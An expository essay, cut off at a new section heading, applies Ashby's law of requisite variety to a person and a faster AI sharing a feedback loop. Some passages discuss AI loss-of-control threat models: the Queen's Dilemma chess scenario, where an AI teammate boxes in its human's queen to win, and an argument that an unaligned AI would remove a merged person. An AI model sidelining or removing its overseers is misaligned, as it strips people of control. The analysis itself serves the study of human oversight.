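# Requisite variety and which component of a feedback loop can regulate it

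## Regulators, targets and the law of requisite variety

A feedback loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target value, and acts to bring it back to that value. The law of requisite variety limits how well any feedback loop can do this. Roughly, a component can hold a quantity steady only if it has enough different responses to counter the different things that would push the quantity away. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who became a leading figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), published the law in 1956 in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Biologists and management theorists adopted the law, and researchers now apply it to AI systems as well.

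Suppose that a person and an AI both act on one quantity, x, such as a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane or the number of degrees by which a reactor is too hot. Various things keep pushing x away from 0, where it should stay. The person checks x and corrects it about once a second, while the AI does so about a hundred times a second. The operating manual lists the person as the controller and the AI as the person's tool. That does not settle which of them keeps x at 0, because a manual can only assign a nominal role. A component's nominal role is the one it has by title, design document or law, and it may not match what the component does. Proposals to merge people with AI through brain implants raise the same question, since such an implant would put a person and a much faster machine into one loop.

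Engineers often use "controller" for the device that makes the corrections, while Ashby used it for whoever decides what the device should aim at. To avoid confusion, this section uses "regulator" for the component whose responses cancel the effect of disturbances on the outcome, and "target-setter" for the component that decides which outcome to maintain.

### Ashby's game

Ashby introduced regulation as a game between two players. Player D is the disturbance, which is anything that would push the outcome off target if nobody responded, and player R is the regulator. A table represents the plant, the part of the world that turns a disturbance and a response into an outcome. D chooses a row, then R sees the row and chooses a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is the target, the value at which the outcome should stay. In Ashby's opening example,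 the target is the letter a.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could just as easily force b on every turn, or c. To do any of these, R has to match its move to D's. If R always answered α, the outcomes would be b, a and c as D played 1, 2 and 3, so D would in effect be choosing the outcome.

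Both players need what Ashby calls variety, which is the number of distinguishable states or moves a thing has, or the logarithm of that number. In this table, D and R each have a variety of three.

In the loop with the person and the AI, the rows are the things that push x (a gust of wind, a slope in the road), the columns are the possible corrections, and the outcome is where x ends up. D and R are roles, and Ashby warned that deciding which parts of a real system fill them can take some care. He also expected people to draw the boundaries wrongly at first and have to move them. If the plant behaves erratically, for example, he recommended counting the erratic part as one more component of D. The game doesn't determine whether the person or the AI is R, so one has to find out which of them responds to D's moves.

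In the next table, D has nine moves and R still has three. This table is also Ashby's, with its columns reordered, which doesn't affect the argument.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | k | f |
| 2 | e | f | k |
| 3 | k | a | m |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | q | c | c |
| 6 | h | m | h |
| 7 | d | d | j |
| 8 | p | j | a |
| 9 | n | h | l |

No letter occurs twice in the same column. Ashby imposed that condition to exclude tables in which R could get a steady result without discriminating between D's moves. R must choose one column for each row. Ashby concludes that these choices always produce at least three different letters (nine divided by three), whether or not any of them is the target.

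The proof goes through the table row by row. Suppose R picks k from column β in the first row. Column β contains only one k, so R must change columns to get k again in the second row, and it takes the k in column γ. In the third row, R takes the k in column α, the only column left. R has now used the k in every column, so the fourth row must bring in a new outcome. For the same reason, that outcome can cover at most three rows before R needs another. In general, if the table has r rows and c columns, a single outcome can cover at most c rows, so r rows need at least r/c outcomes.

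That figure is a minimum, and a given table may keep R well above it. In this table, R cannot get down to three letters. The fourth row offers only b and the fifth only c or q, and none of these letters appears in any other row. Working through the rest by hand shows that the best R can do is five letters: k for the first three rows, b for the fourth, c for the fifth, h for rows six and nine, and j for rows seven and eight. R needs enough moves to regulate, but having enough does not guarantee that they are the right ones.

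Suppose that a disturbance would leave x at some whole number from 0 to 8, that the target is 0, and that the regulator can subtract 0, 1 or 2. It can then reduce the nine possible results to three: 0, 3 and 6. Another regulator, which can subtract 0, 3 or 6, can reduce them to 0, 1 and 2. Both regulators have a variety of three and reach Ashby's floor exactly, but the first sometimes leaves x six units from its target, while the second never leaves it more than two units away. Variety counts distinct moves or outcomes without measuring their size, so one has to check a component's output range, the size of the largest push it can exert, separately.

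### The same limit in bits

Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. Write V(D), V(R) and V(O) for the varieties of the disturbance, the regulator and the outcome, each as a logarithm to base 2, so that the unit is the bit. Then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

Nine disturbances are 3.17 bits and three responses are 1.58 bits, so at least 1.58 bits must remain in the outcome, which is three outcomes again. With V(D) fixed, the only way to lower the floor is to raise V(R). Ashby's slogan for this was that only variety can destroy variety. (Anyone who looks the formula up should know that Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, a history of systems thinking, prints the inequality sign the other way round. That would turn a limit on regulators into a promise that every regulator with enough moves succeeds.)

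Ryan points out that the law is a mathematical theorem, not a law of physics. Ashby emphasized this, comparing the law to the fact that four objects can be arranged in a square but three cannot. A faster processor can give a regulator more variety, but no faster processor or cleverer circuit could overturn the law, because its proof doesn't depend on what the regulator is made of.

Counting treats all disturbances alike, though some are much commoner than others. Entropy corrects for that. The entropy H of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits, and for equally likely values it is the same as the logarithm of their number. Let H(R|D) stand for the uncertainty about R's move that remains for someone who knows D's move. One can write the joint entropy of D and R in two ways:

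H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

The rule against repeats within a column becomes the condition that, with R's move fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R). Putting H(O|R) in place of H(D|R) gives

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(O|R).

Knowing R's move can never increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(O|R) is at most H(O). Making that replacement and rearranging gives Ashby's result:

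H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015), a paper that extends the law to quantum systems, describes a useless regulator that always responds in the same way. Its H(R) is zero, so all the entropy of the disturbance reaches the outcome. A regulator that responds at random is no better. Its H(R) may be large, but its responses are independent of the disturbance, so H(R|D) is equally large and the two terms cancel. Only the part of a regulator's variety that depends on the disturbance can reduce the outcome's entropy. In the best case, the disturbance fully determines the regulator's response, so H(R|D) is zero and the lower bound on the outcome's entropy is H(D) − H(R).

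The entropy form is less strict than the counting form because it weights disturbances by how often they occur. Suppose one of nine disturbances occurs 92 per cent of the time and the other eight 1 per cent each. The entropy of the disturbance is then only about 0.64 bits, while a regulator that uses two moves equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, so the entropy floor alone does not rule out perfect regulation. By the counting form, nine rows and two columns still leave at least five different outcomes. Most of these would be rare and barely affect the average, but if one of them is a crash, the average is the wrong measure.

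### The regulator as a channel

To respond differently to different disturbances, a regulator must receive information about them and be able to vary its response accordingly. If it cannot tell two disturbances apart, it gives both the same response, and the rule against repeats then produces two different outcomes. The same happens if it can tell them apart but has only one response. Ashby concluded that a regulator's power to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Channel capacity is the most information, in bits per second, that can pass through a component or link. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes cybernetics as a theory for AI agents, likewise states that whatever part of the disturbance's entropy exceeds the channel's capacity appears in the output, even if the regulator is otherwise perfect.

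Claude Shannon had already proved something very similar about telephone and telegraph lines. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, describes a noisy line and an observer who can see both what was sent and what was received. The observer sends corrections to the receiver over a second line, the correction channel. Theorem 10 shows that this channel needs a capacity equal to the equivocation, Shannon's name for the uncertainty about the original message that remains after the garbled version is received. With that capacity, the observer can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, but with any less, this is impossible.

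In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, and one in a hundred arrives wrong. The equivocation is 81 bits a second. This is more than the ten digits a second that need correcting because the observer has to convey which ten they are.

Ashby translates noise as disturbance, the correction channel as the regulator, and the message as one that never changes, since the aim is to keep the outcome constant. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a reprint of a 1958 paper, Ashby (1991) recalled that he noticed the connection only after he had found the law. Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory* calls the theorem an isomorph of the law, meaning that the two have the same structure.

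The match is very close when capacity is too small, which makes success impossible, but looser when capacity is sufficient. Shannon could guarantee success with sufficient capacity because his observer may encode the corrections in long blocks, and he noted that nearly ideal encoding generally requires a long delay. A regulator can seldom wait that long, because x drifts while it assembles a block. Ashby's law also does not guarantee success when the regulator has enough variety, as the nine-row table showed.

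Expressing capacity as a rate lets us estimate how much disturbance a real loop can handle. In an exercise by Ashby, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room at most once every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty positions each second. The telegraph therefore carries about 0.6 bits a second and the wheel about 5.6, for a total of about 6.3. In practice, this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten it normally amount to no more than about 6.3 bits a second, at least counting only differences that require different responses.

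In another of Ashby's exercises, the regulator does worse. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence reports come through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, against the enemy's ten million. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits. More signallers would not be enough, because his orders have even less capacity than his intelligence reports.

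The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of the person and the AI. If each chooses among eight possible corrections, one correction carries at most three bits. The person, at one correction a second, is then limited to 3 bits a second, and the AI, at a hundred, to 300. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats frequency as a separate dimension of variety. Its example is a heating system that reads the room's temperature once a year, which will not keep the room comfortable however powerful the heater is. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do in operation, since someone may have configured an adequate heater never to run at full power. It argues that the law applies to the variety a system actually exercises. On that reading, 3 and 300 bits a second are upper limits. An AI that could make a hundred corrections a second but always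 makes the same one has an effective variety of zero bits.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how far a real channel can fall below its maximum capacity. The paper concerns loops in which one language model judges another's output so that failures can be corrected, and it treats the judge as the sensing half of a regulator. A judge that reports a score from 1 to 5 can convey at most 2.32 bits per response, but the scores in the experiment carried only 1.56. When the judge could use richer formats, from free text up to a structured certificate, the formats ranked by how accurate the reports were, not by how many bits they contained. This fits the entropy form of the law, in which variety that does not follow the disturbance does not contribute to regulation.

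### Regulators that work only from the error

In Ashby's game, R sees D's move before answering it, but many regulators can't sense a disturbance until it has had some effect. Ashby's example was a water bath with a thermostat. If someone lowers a cold flask into the bath, the thermostat detects the disturbance only when the water begins to cool. A regulator of this kind is error-controlled. One that senses the disturbance itself is cause-controlled and, as *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* notes, may in principle be perfect.

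An error-controlled regulator R, whose move depends only on the outcome, cannot reduce the number of different outcomes if no column of the table contains a repeat. R always answers a given outcome k with the same move, so k always comes from the same column. That column contains k only once, so only one row, and therefore only one disturbance, can produce it. Since every outcome belongs to a single disturbance, there are as many different outcomes as disturbances, however many moves R has.

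Ashby also gave an informal reason. An error-controlled regulator gets information about the disturbance through the disturbance's effect on the outcome. The more constant it keeps the outcome, the less information it gets, and if it kept the outcome perfectly constant, it would get none.

Yet thermostats work. Ashby's explanation was that most real quantities are continuous, so that a small error is tolerable and can serve as a warning against a large one. A little algebra shows what the regulator gives up and what it gets. Let a disturbance be one that would move x by an amount d if nobody responded, and let the regulator push back with g times whatever error remains. The number g is its gain, which is how strongly it responds to a given error. The error e settles where e = d − ge, so

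e = d / (1 + g).

With a gain of 9, a disturbance of 10 leaves an error of 1 and a disturbance of 20 leaves an error of 2. With a gain of 99, the errors are 0.1 and 0.2. The two disturbances still produce different outcomes, as the proof requires, but the outcomes are closer together and closer to the target. If x matters only to the nearest whole unit, the regulator with a gain of 99 has made the outcomes indistinguishable and, in that sense, has removed the variety.

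Engineers can do better against a constant disturbance by building a regulator that keeps increasing its push for as long as any error remains. Its move depends on the whole history of the error, not just its present value, so the proof above does not cover it. It can eventually bring x back to exactly 0, although it still needs an error before it can start to act.

The size of that starting error depends on how often the regulator looks. If something begins to push x away at two units a second, the person, who looks once a second, may find x two units off before making any correction. The AI would find it 0.02 units off. This problem doesn't arise in Ashby's original game, where R finishes its move before the plant begins to respond, as when a mouse sees a cat coming and reaches its hole before the cat can strike. For cases where R can't finish in time, Ashby advised speeding up the flow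 of information to the regulator if possible, and otherwise making the imperfect regulation as good as circumstances allow.

### Buffering, and a bacterium with two moves

All these proofs rely heavily on the rule that no outcome occurs twice in a column, but many real plants break it. Ashby also gave a table for this case, with five rows and four columns, in which one column reads a, a, a, a, b. If the target is a, R can choose that column every time without looking at D's move and still win on four rows out of five, because the plant itself absorbs most of the disturbance. If D never uses the fifth row, R always wins.

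The proof needs only a small change. If an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, then a single outcome can cover k times c rows, and the floor drops from r/c to r/(kc). In logarithms, with K for the logarithm of k,

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn set out this version in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, and call the effect buffering. A tortoise's shell and a seal's blubber are both buffers. In the loop with x, a heavy vehicle that hardly moves in a light wind has some buffering, which neither the person nor the AI provides.

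Heylighen and Joslyn use the extra term, K, to correct a popular overstatement of the law. A regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces if K is zero and the outcome must be perfectly constant, but not in general. The overstatement still appears in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, which takes the law to mean that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances, and includes no term for what the environment absorbs.

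Their counterexample is a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons. It has two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements, yet it copes with a great many different threats and opportunities in its surroundings.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the surroundings can be in about a thousand states (10 bits of disturbance) and the regulator has two actions (1 bit of response). Without buffering, at least 9 bits should remain in the outcome, which is around five hundred distinguishable results, most of them presumably bad. This leaves the question of what happens to those 9 bits.

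Part of the answer is how one counts disturbances. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022), which extends the law to systems with many components, treats two states of the environment as different only if they call for different behaviour. Ryan makes the same point and adds that any real application of the law depends on getting this count right. A bacterium does not need a separate response to each poison. If it only has to tell whether things are getting better or worse, the thousand states reduce to two, and two actions are enough.

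Time also allows a simple regulator to succeed. A bacterium in a bad place moves at random until it happens to reach a better one, then slows down. Heylighen and Joslyn describe this as a spontaneous loss of variety, since many different starting points lead to the same kind of end state. Ashby named the method "hunt and stick". One of his examples was flypaper, which doesn't respond to any particular fly but reduces the number of flies in a room towards zero, because the paper is the only place where a fly stops. He also described how to build such a regulator. Its input has two values, good and bad, and it keeps everything moving while the input is bad and lets everything rest once the input is good.

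So the bacterium is a counterexample to the slogan but not to the theorem. It also shows that a poor regulator can be slow. A random search in which each move has a one in a hundred chance of success takes a hundred moves on average, which is about a second for the AI and more than a minute and a half for the person. Whether the wait is tolerable depends on how much damage x can do in the meantime.

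If one calculates the buffering, K, only afterwards, as whatever number makes the inequality true, the law can never fail and is therefore useless. It is better to measure K separately by holding the regulator still, applying the disturbances, and counting the different outcomes the plant produces by itself. The regulator's contribution is then the change in that count when it is allowed to act.

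### What the table takes for granted

Ashby's results all assume a table whose entries are already known. In a real loop, people often do not know the entries, and the plant can change. For example, a correction that used to bring x back to 0 may stop doing so when the road is wet. Chin and colleagues observe that this is a particular difficulty in social systems, where norms and beliefs change without the designer seeing it, so variety that is sufficient now may not be sufficient later. The theorem still holds for the new table, but calculations based on the old one no longer apply.

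Ashby also took the set of acceptable outcomes as given. He was explicit that one has to know what is wanted before one can discuss regulation. A cat, for example, has to keep itself dry, while a fish has to keep itself wet. The same regulator can succeed or fail depending on which outcomes are acceptable, even if its moves and the plant's stay the same. The earlier regulator, which can subtract 0, 3 or 6 from x, leaves x at 0, 1 or 2. It is perfect if anything up to 2 is acceptable, but it fails on six of the nine disturbances if only 0 is.

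Chin and colleagues list setting goals and having requisite variety as separate requirements for being in control. Ashby also uses a separate letter for whoever picks the target, distinct from R. In his three-by-three table, R needs three moves whichever of a, b or c is the target, so the amount of variety R uses doesn't show which one was chosen. Similarly, someone who saw x stay at 0 through every gust could infer that some component had the requisite variety, or that the plant was well buffered, but not whether the person or the AI had picked 0.

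## The view that the faster component becomes the regulator

One view is that capacity determines which component keeps x at 0, regardless of the person's role in the operating manual.

1. A component can cancel no more disturbance than its channel capacity allows.
2. A person's channel capacity is small, at about 10 bits a second.
3. The quantities that a person shares with a fast AI face more disturbance than that, some of which the AI itself creates.
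4. Giving the person the title of regulator adds nothing to the person's capacity.
5. So only the AI can keep those quantities on target.

The first premise is the channel form of Ashby's law, which is a theorem. The other premises are about particular people, machines and surroundings, so they need evidence.

### A title adds no capacity

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby argued that Hitler's control over Germany, though commonly described as total, amounted to only one man-power of regulation under the law of requisite variety. A dictator can read only so many reports and give only so many orders in a day, and his title does not raise either limit. If each person in a country of sixty million can handle 10 bits a second, the country can handle 600 million bits a second, of which the dictator contributes 10.

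Ashby added that the future would have to test whether this claim was true, and that for the moment its chief virtue was being exact and uncompromising. The claim concerns only the cancelling of disturbances, so it is consistent with the fact that a great many Germans did things because Hitler wanted them done. Ashby went on immediately to discuss the target-setter, whom the regulator must obey, so he can hardly have meant that a dictator has no more influence than anyone else.

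The view also relies on speed. In Ashby's basic game, the regulator R finishes its move before the plant begins to respond, and Ashby noted that this assumes R is much faster than the plant. A person who needs a second to react cannot regulate something in this way if it goes wrong within a tenth of a second.

However, Ashby was comparing the regulator with the plant, not with another possible regulator. Suppose x is a reactor's temperature and drifts by one degree an hour. In that hour, the person, who checks once a second, reads the temperature 3,600 times, and the AI reads it 360,000 times. Both are fast enough, so the AI's extra speed is not evidence that it is the regulator. The defensible version of the view is that a component too slow for the disturbances cannot be the regulator. Whether the person is too slow depends on how often they check and how quickly the disturbances change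 x.

### Ten bits a second

The figure of 10 bits a second comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which reviews measurements spanning most of a century. Zheng and Meister work out how many different actions a person could take in a given time, count only the differences that matter to the task, and convert the result to bits.

The first example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. If all 32 keys were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 5 bits, and the rate would be 50 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters. How hard they strike a key doesn't count, because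 it doesn't change the text.

Other tasks separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a competitor who studies it for 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. These are some of the other rates that Zheng and Meister collected:

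| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal in the laboratory | about 5 |
| Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Professional StarCraft | 10 |
| Laboratory movement tasks, at best | 10–12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

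Ten bits a second is therefore only a rough order of magnitude. Speech appears in the table at 39 bits a second, but when Zheng and Meister apply the calculation for a typist to a narrator who reads 160 words a minute, they get 13. The choice of counting method alone can triple the result. Angle summarises the same evidence as a bottleneck of less than 50 bits a second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant company Paradromics.

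The rows most relevant to a loop that holds x at 0 are the two games, the choice of responses and the movement tasks, because in each a person keeps reacting to something that changes. Their rates are between 5 and 12 bits a second. In one exercise, Ashby supposes that a general can dictate 500 bits of orders a minute, or 8.3 bits a second, which is in the same range.

This uncertainty about the person's capacity doesn't change which of the two has more, because the AI's limit of 300 bits a second is thirty times the person's capacity if the person manages 10, and six times if the person manages 50.

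Zheng and Meister also answer several objections that the estimate is far too low. They argue that if photographic memory existed, people who had it would win the memory championships, yet the champions take in information at roughly the usual rate. In the most striking contrary report, one person seemed to memorise images of 10,000 random dots after studying each image for two minutes, which would require nearly 100 bits a second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report, partly because no supporting studies followed it.

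They consider the impression of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail an illusion. Resolution falls off steeply away from the centre of gaze, and people do not notice because they can look directly at whatever interests them. They also reject the idea that the brain absorbs vastly more information unconsciously. When experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, the kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised, but learning that orientations now cover 40 degrees instead of 180 provides only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information.

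These answers concern perception and memory, but using the estimate as a limit on regulation raises a different difficulty. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that the estimate measures high-level choices and leaves out most of what it takes to carry them out. Someone who turns one face of a Rubik's cube also adjusts their grip, coordinates muscles and corrects by touch. These adjustments are fast and finely timed, but they add nothing to the estimate because they all serve a single choice.

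Under Ashby's law, a response that cancels a disturbance counts as regulation whether or not anyone chose it. A passenger who stays upright on a swaying bus is regulating very well with hardly a thought. The limit of 10 bits a second therefore applies most clearly to decisions, such as whether to approve a payment or reroute a vehicle, and it may understate what people can regulate through balance or trained movement.

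### What an implant would add

A brain-computer interface is a device that records neural activity, stimulates it, or both. According to Scientific American, Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes such implants, is bothered by how slow speech and writing are, and wants an interface that would let the brain communicate directly with a computer. An implant could remove the limit of 10 bits a second if the person's mouth and hands impose it, but not if the limit is in the brain itself.

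Jiang distinguishes how much neural activity a device records, how much a decoder can extract from it, and how much the person has selected and confirmed as what they mean. Adding electrodes directly increases only the amount recorded. A word can be active in the brain's language system while it is still one of several candidates, and a person can prepare a movement and then cancel it. A device that acted on everything it decoded would therefore do things the person had not decided to do, while one that waited for confirmation could act only as fast as the person confirmed its actions.

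Current results fit this picture. Jiang puts an interface's output of words or commands at tens of bits a second, even where the device must record vastly more raw data to recover it. By Zheng and Meister's arithmetic, an implant that let a paralysed person write 120 words a minute would carry 10 bits a second, the same as the typist's keyboard. That would be an enormous gain for someone who can neither type nor speak, but it would still be only a thirtieth of the capacity of the AI in the example. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink device with a huge number of channels may convey language about as fast as a phone call.

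Software that predicts the next word can make text appear faster, and Jiang counts this as a real gain in communication. But the most predictable words carry the least information. A decoder can therefore raise the words per minute by supplying these words itself, while the person contributes hardly any more information per second.

Jiang does not regard the ceiling as proven. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and outputs, so there may be a faster internal stream of plans that a future implant could reach. The blindfolded cubers are some evidence against this, because they tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If slow hands were the limit, turning would take much longer. The card memorisers take in only about 18 bits a second, even though they don't have to produce anything while they study the pack. Neither case directly measures an internal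 stream of plans, so the question remains open, but anyone who expects implants to yield thousands of bits a second is assuming a stream that nobody has yet observed.

Even a real improvement might not last. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by niplav, collects arguments for and against using implants to help keep AI systems aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intend. One argument against is that implants mostly speed up interaction by a constant factor. If an implant makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the benefit disappears once the AI becomes twice as fast or twice as intelligent. In the example, the person would go from 10 bits a second to 20 and the AI from 300 to 600, so the ratio would still be thirty to one. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, ended up slightly more favourable to implants than before, but gave the constant factor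 as a central reason for not taking them seriously as an approach to alignment.

niplav also argues that the person becomes the bottleneck of a merged system once the AI surpasses people at most of what the task requires. The person thinks more slowly, and the AI's increasingly alien concepts need translating into human ones. The pair may still outperform the person alone, but AI systems without a person in them could outcompete it.

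How much the person limits the loop depends on how the person and the AI are connected. If each can act on x directly, their capacities add up to at most 310 bits a second, and removing the person would reduce the total by about 3 per cent. If every correction has to pass through the person, the whole loop is limited to 10 bits a second and most of the AI's capacity goes unused. Anyone competing against AI-only systems then has a reason to stop requiring the person's approval. Dropping that requirement would make the loop faster, but the person would then contribute very little to keeping x at 0.

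### Where the disturbances come from

A capacity of 10 bits a second is plenty if little goes wrong. Ashby's ship normally needed no more than about 6.3 bits a second, which one person could in principle supply. The argument therefore requires an estimate, for each loop, of the disturbances that the plant does not absorb by itself.

Chin and colleagues argue that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it, and that systems far short of superintelligence can cause this loss. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. By that definition, a farmer who gives a machine perfectly clear orders but can no longer get a harvest has lost control of his harvest.

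Chin and colleagues' account of variety also explains how an AI could overwhelm a person without greater force, since the person may instead lack reaction time or reach. Someone with a strong enough emergency brake may press it too late, or may have no brake on the machine they need to stop. If, as Chin and colleagues hold, only the variety that a system actually uses counts, the capacity argument also overestimates the person's ability to regulate, because a supervisor who could contribute 10 bits a second contributes none after they stop watching.

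Whether the AI itself creates disturbances depends on how it chooses among its eight steering corrections. If its choices are unrelated to the wind, they could add as much as 300 bits of disturbance a second. The person could remove at most 10 of these, so without buffering at least 290 would reach x. If the AI steers against the wind, its moves follow from the gusts and cancel them, so they add no disturbance to x.

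The same moves cannot both disturb x and hold it at 0. Anyone who counts the AI's moves as disturbance to show that the person is overwhelmed, and then credits the AI with holding x steady, is counting the same moves as both disturbance and regulation. Both claims can be true if they concern different quantities. For example, an AI might keep a car in the middle of its lane with constant small jerks of the wheel that make the passengers sick. It would then be regulating the car's position while disturbing the passengers' comfort. If an AI disturbs x faster than anyone can respond, x will probably wander, with nothing regulating it.

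### The Queen's Dilemma

In a chess thought experiment called the Queen's Dilemma, an AI plays White against a team made up of a person and another AI. Before each of the team's moves, the person rolls a die. On a six, the person may only move the queen or pass. On any other roll, the AI teammate moves, and it may move any piece, including the queen. The die represents the difference in speed between the person and the AI. In a game of forty moves, the person would get about seven turns.

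If the person has told the AI to put winning above everything else, the AI might arrange Black's pieces so that the queen has few places to go and the person has few chances to blunder. The person could still make any legal queen move on a six, but those moves would matter less and less, particularly as the gap in skill widened.

The thought experiment's author cited Ashby's law as suggesting fundamental limits on human control over more capable systems. A reader asked how the law leads to that conclusion, since it only sets a minimum on the number of outcomes a regulator can achieve, and guessed that the person was supposed to be the regulator and the AI the disturbance. The author gave a similar answer, saying that in a world full of advanced AIs, the AIs are a source of disturbance and people need a correction channel with enough capacity to protect what they value.

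That is a legitimate use of the law, but it fits White better than it fits Black's AI. Black's AI responds to White's moves, so it is closer to being the regulator, and to it the person's erratic queen moves are one more disturbance to deal with. The law explains why a person with seven queen moves could not hold off White alone. The partner would box in the queen because of the order to win at all costs and the person's weakness at chess, neither of which comes from the law.

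Another reader doubted that a fully aligned partner would do it. Chess players usually want both to play and to win, so a partner that shared all the player's wishes would accept a somewhat lower chance of winning to leave the player some real choices. If "winning" somehow already included the wish to play, the player would have nothing to complain about.

The same reader considered a partner that wants only to win. The person could then threaten to make bad moves unless the AI allowed them some control. The AI could prevent this by trapping the queen completely, but it would then be playing without its strongest piece against an unhandicapped opponent, so it might prefer to bargain. This seems right, although the threat matters less as the AI becomes strong enough to win without a queen.

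The outcome in each of these cases depends on what the AI is trying to achieve, which cannot be learned by counting moves. niplav's related claim, that an unaligned AI merged with a person would have a reason to remove the person, also depends on the AI's goal. It assumes that the AI maximises something the person does not share as a goal and might interfere with.

### Whether the better model wins

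An AI might have more capacity than a person, and it might also understand the person better than the person understands it. One of Ashby's later results can seem to imply that this better understanding would make the AI the regulator. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system in some state S, a regulator that makes a move R, and an outcome Z determined by S and R. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator makes exactly one move for each state of the system, so that R is a function of S.

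The proof relies on the fact that entropy falls when probabilities become more unequal. Suppose that in a certain state the regulator sometimes makes a move that leads to outcome a and sometimes one that leads to b. Suppose also that, over all states, a occurs 60 per cent of the time and b 40 per cent. The outcome entropy is then 0.97 bits. If the regulator makes the first move more often in that state, so that the totals become 70 and 30, the entropy drops to 0.88. A regulator that mixes moves with different outcomes in the same state can therefore always lower the entropy, so an optimal one never does this. It may still alternate between moves that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them.

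In Ashby's three-by-three game, R wins by giving a different reply to each of D's moves, so anyone who saw only R's moves could work out D's. In this sense, a regulator "is a model" of what it regulates. Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must model its environment to the extent that it succeeds as a regulator.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* presents the proof and objects to the title. The theorem establishes only that the regulator's move depends on the state in a fixed way, and a regulator that makes the same move in every state satisfies that condition. For example, if D never uses the fifth row of Ashby's buffered table, R can win with the same move every time, and its moves then carry no information about D. Low entropy is also a weak standard of goodness, since a thermostat that reliably heated a living room to 350°F would meet it.

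Readers of that explanation also disagreed about whether the theorem covers feedback loops. One argued that it does not, because an ordinary thermostat senses the outcome, not the state of the system. Others replied that one can break a loop into short time steps and apply the theorem to each. Conant and Ashby meant to include regulators that work from the error. But their proof lets the regulator use any rule that pairs states with moves, and a device that senses only the outcome may be unable to follow the best of those rules.

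The good regulator theorem concerns one regulator and one system, so it does not rank two rival components. It implies that a good regulator's behavior depends on the system's state, but the converse does not hold. A meteorologist, for example, can model a storm in great detail without controlling it.

Knowing more about the other party can still help, for a reason Conant and Ashby give before their theorem. They consider regulators that respond to the cause of an error better than those that wait for the error itself. For example, a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat if the blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

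An AI that could predict the person's next correction would have a similar advantage, because it could respond before the correction reached x. An implant might make such predictions easier, since, as Jiang notes, a decoder may be able to detect that someone is about to reach for an object or say a word. A wider interface could therefore give the AI much more information about the person while only slightly increasing how much the person can communicate to it.

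### Regulating without choosing the target

The capacity argument implies that if the disturbances to x exceed what the person can cancel and what the plant absorbs, and x stays at 0 anyway, then the person alone is not keeping it there. In a loop with only two components, the AI must be doing at least the part of the regulating that the person cannot. If the disturbances arrive at 300 bits a second and the plant absorbs none of them, the AI must be doing nearly all of the regulating.

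This does not mean that the AI's goals prevail, because the person may have chosen the target of 0. Chin and colleagues call whatever sets the goals the "entity" and whatever it uses to achieve them the "system", and they allow the two to overlap to any degree. The capacity argument shows that the AI does most of the regulating within the system. Concluding that the AI's goals prevail requires the further premise that the component that regulates also chooses the target, or can disregard one that someone else has chosen.

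## The view that the slower component governs by setting the target

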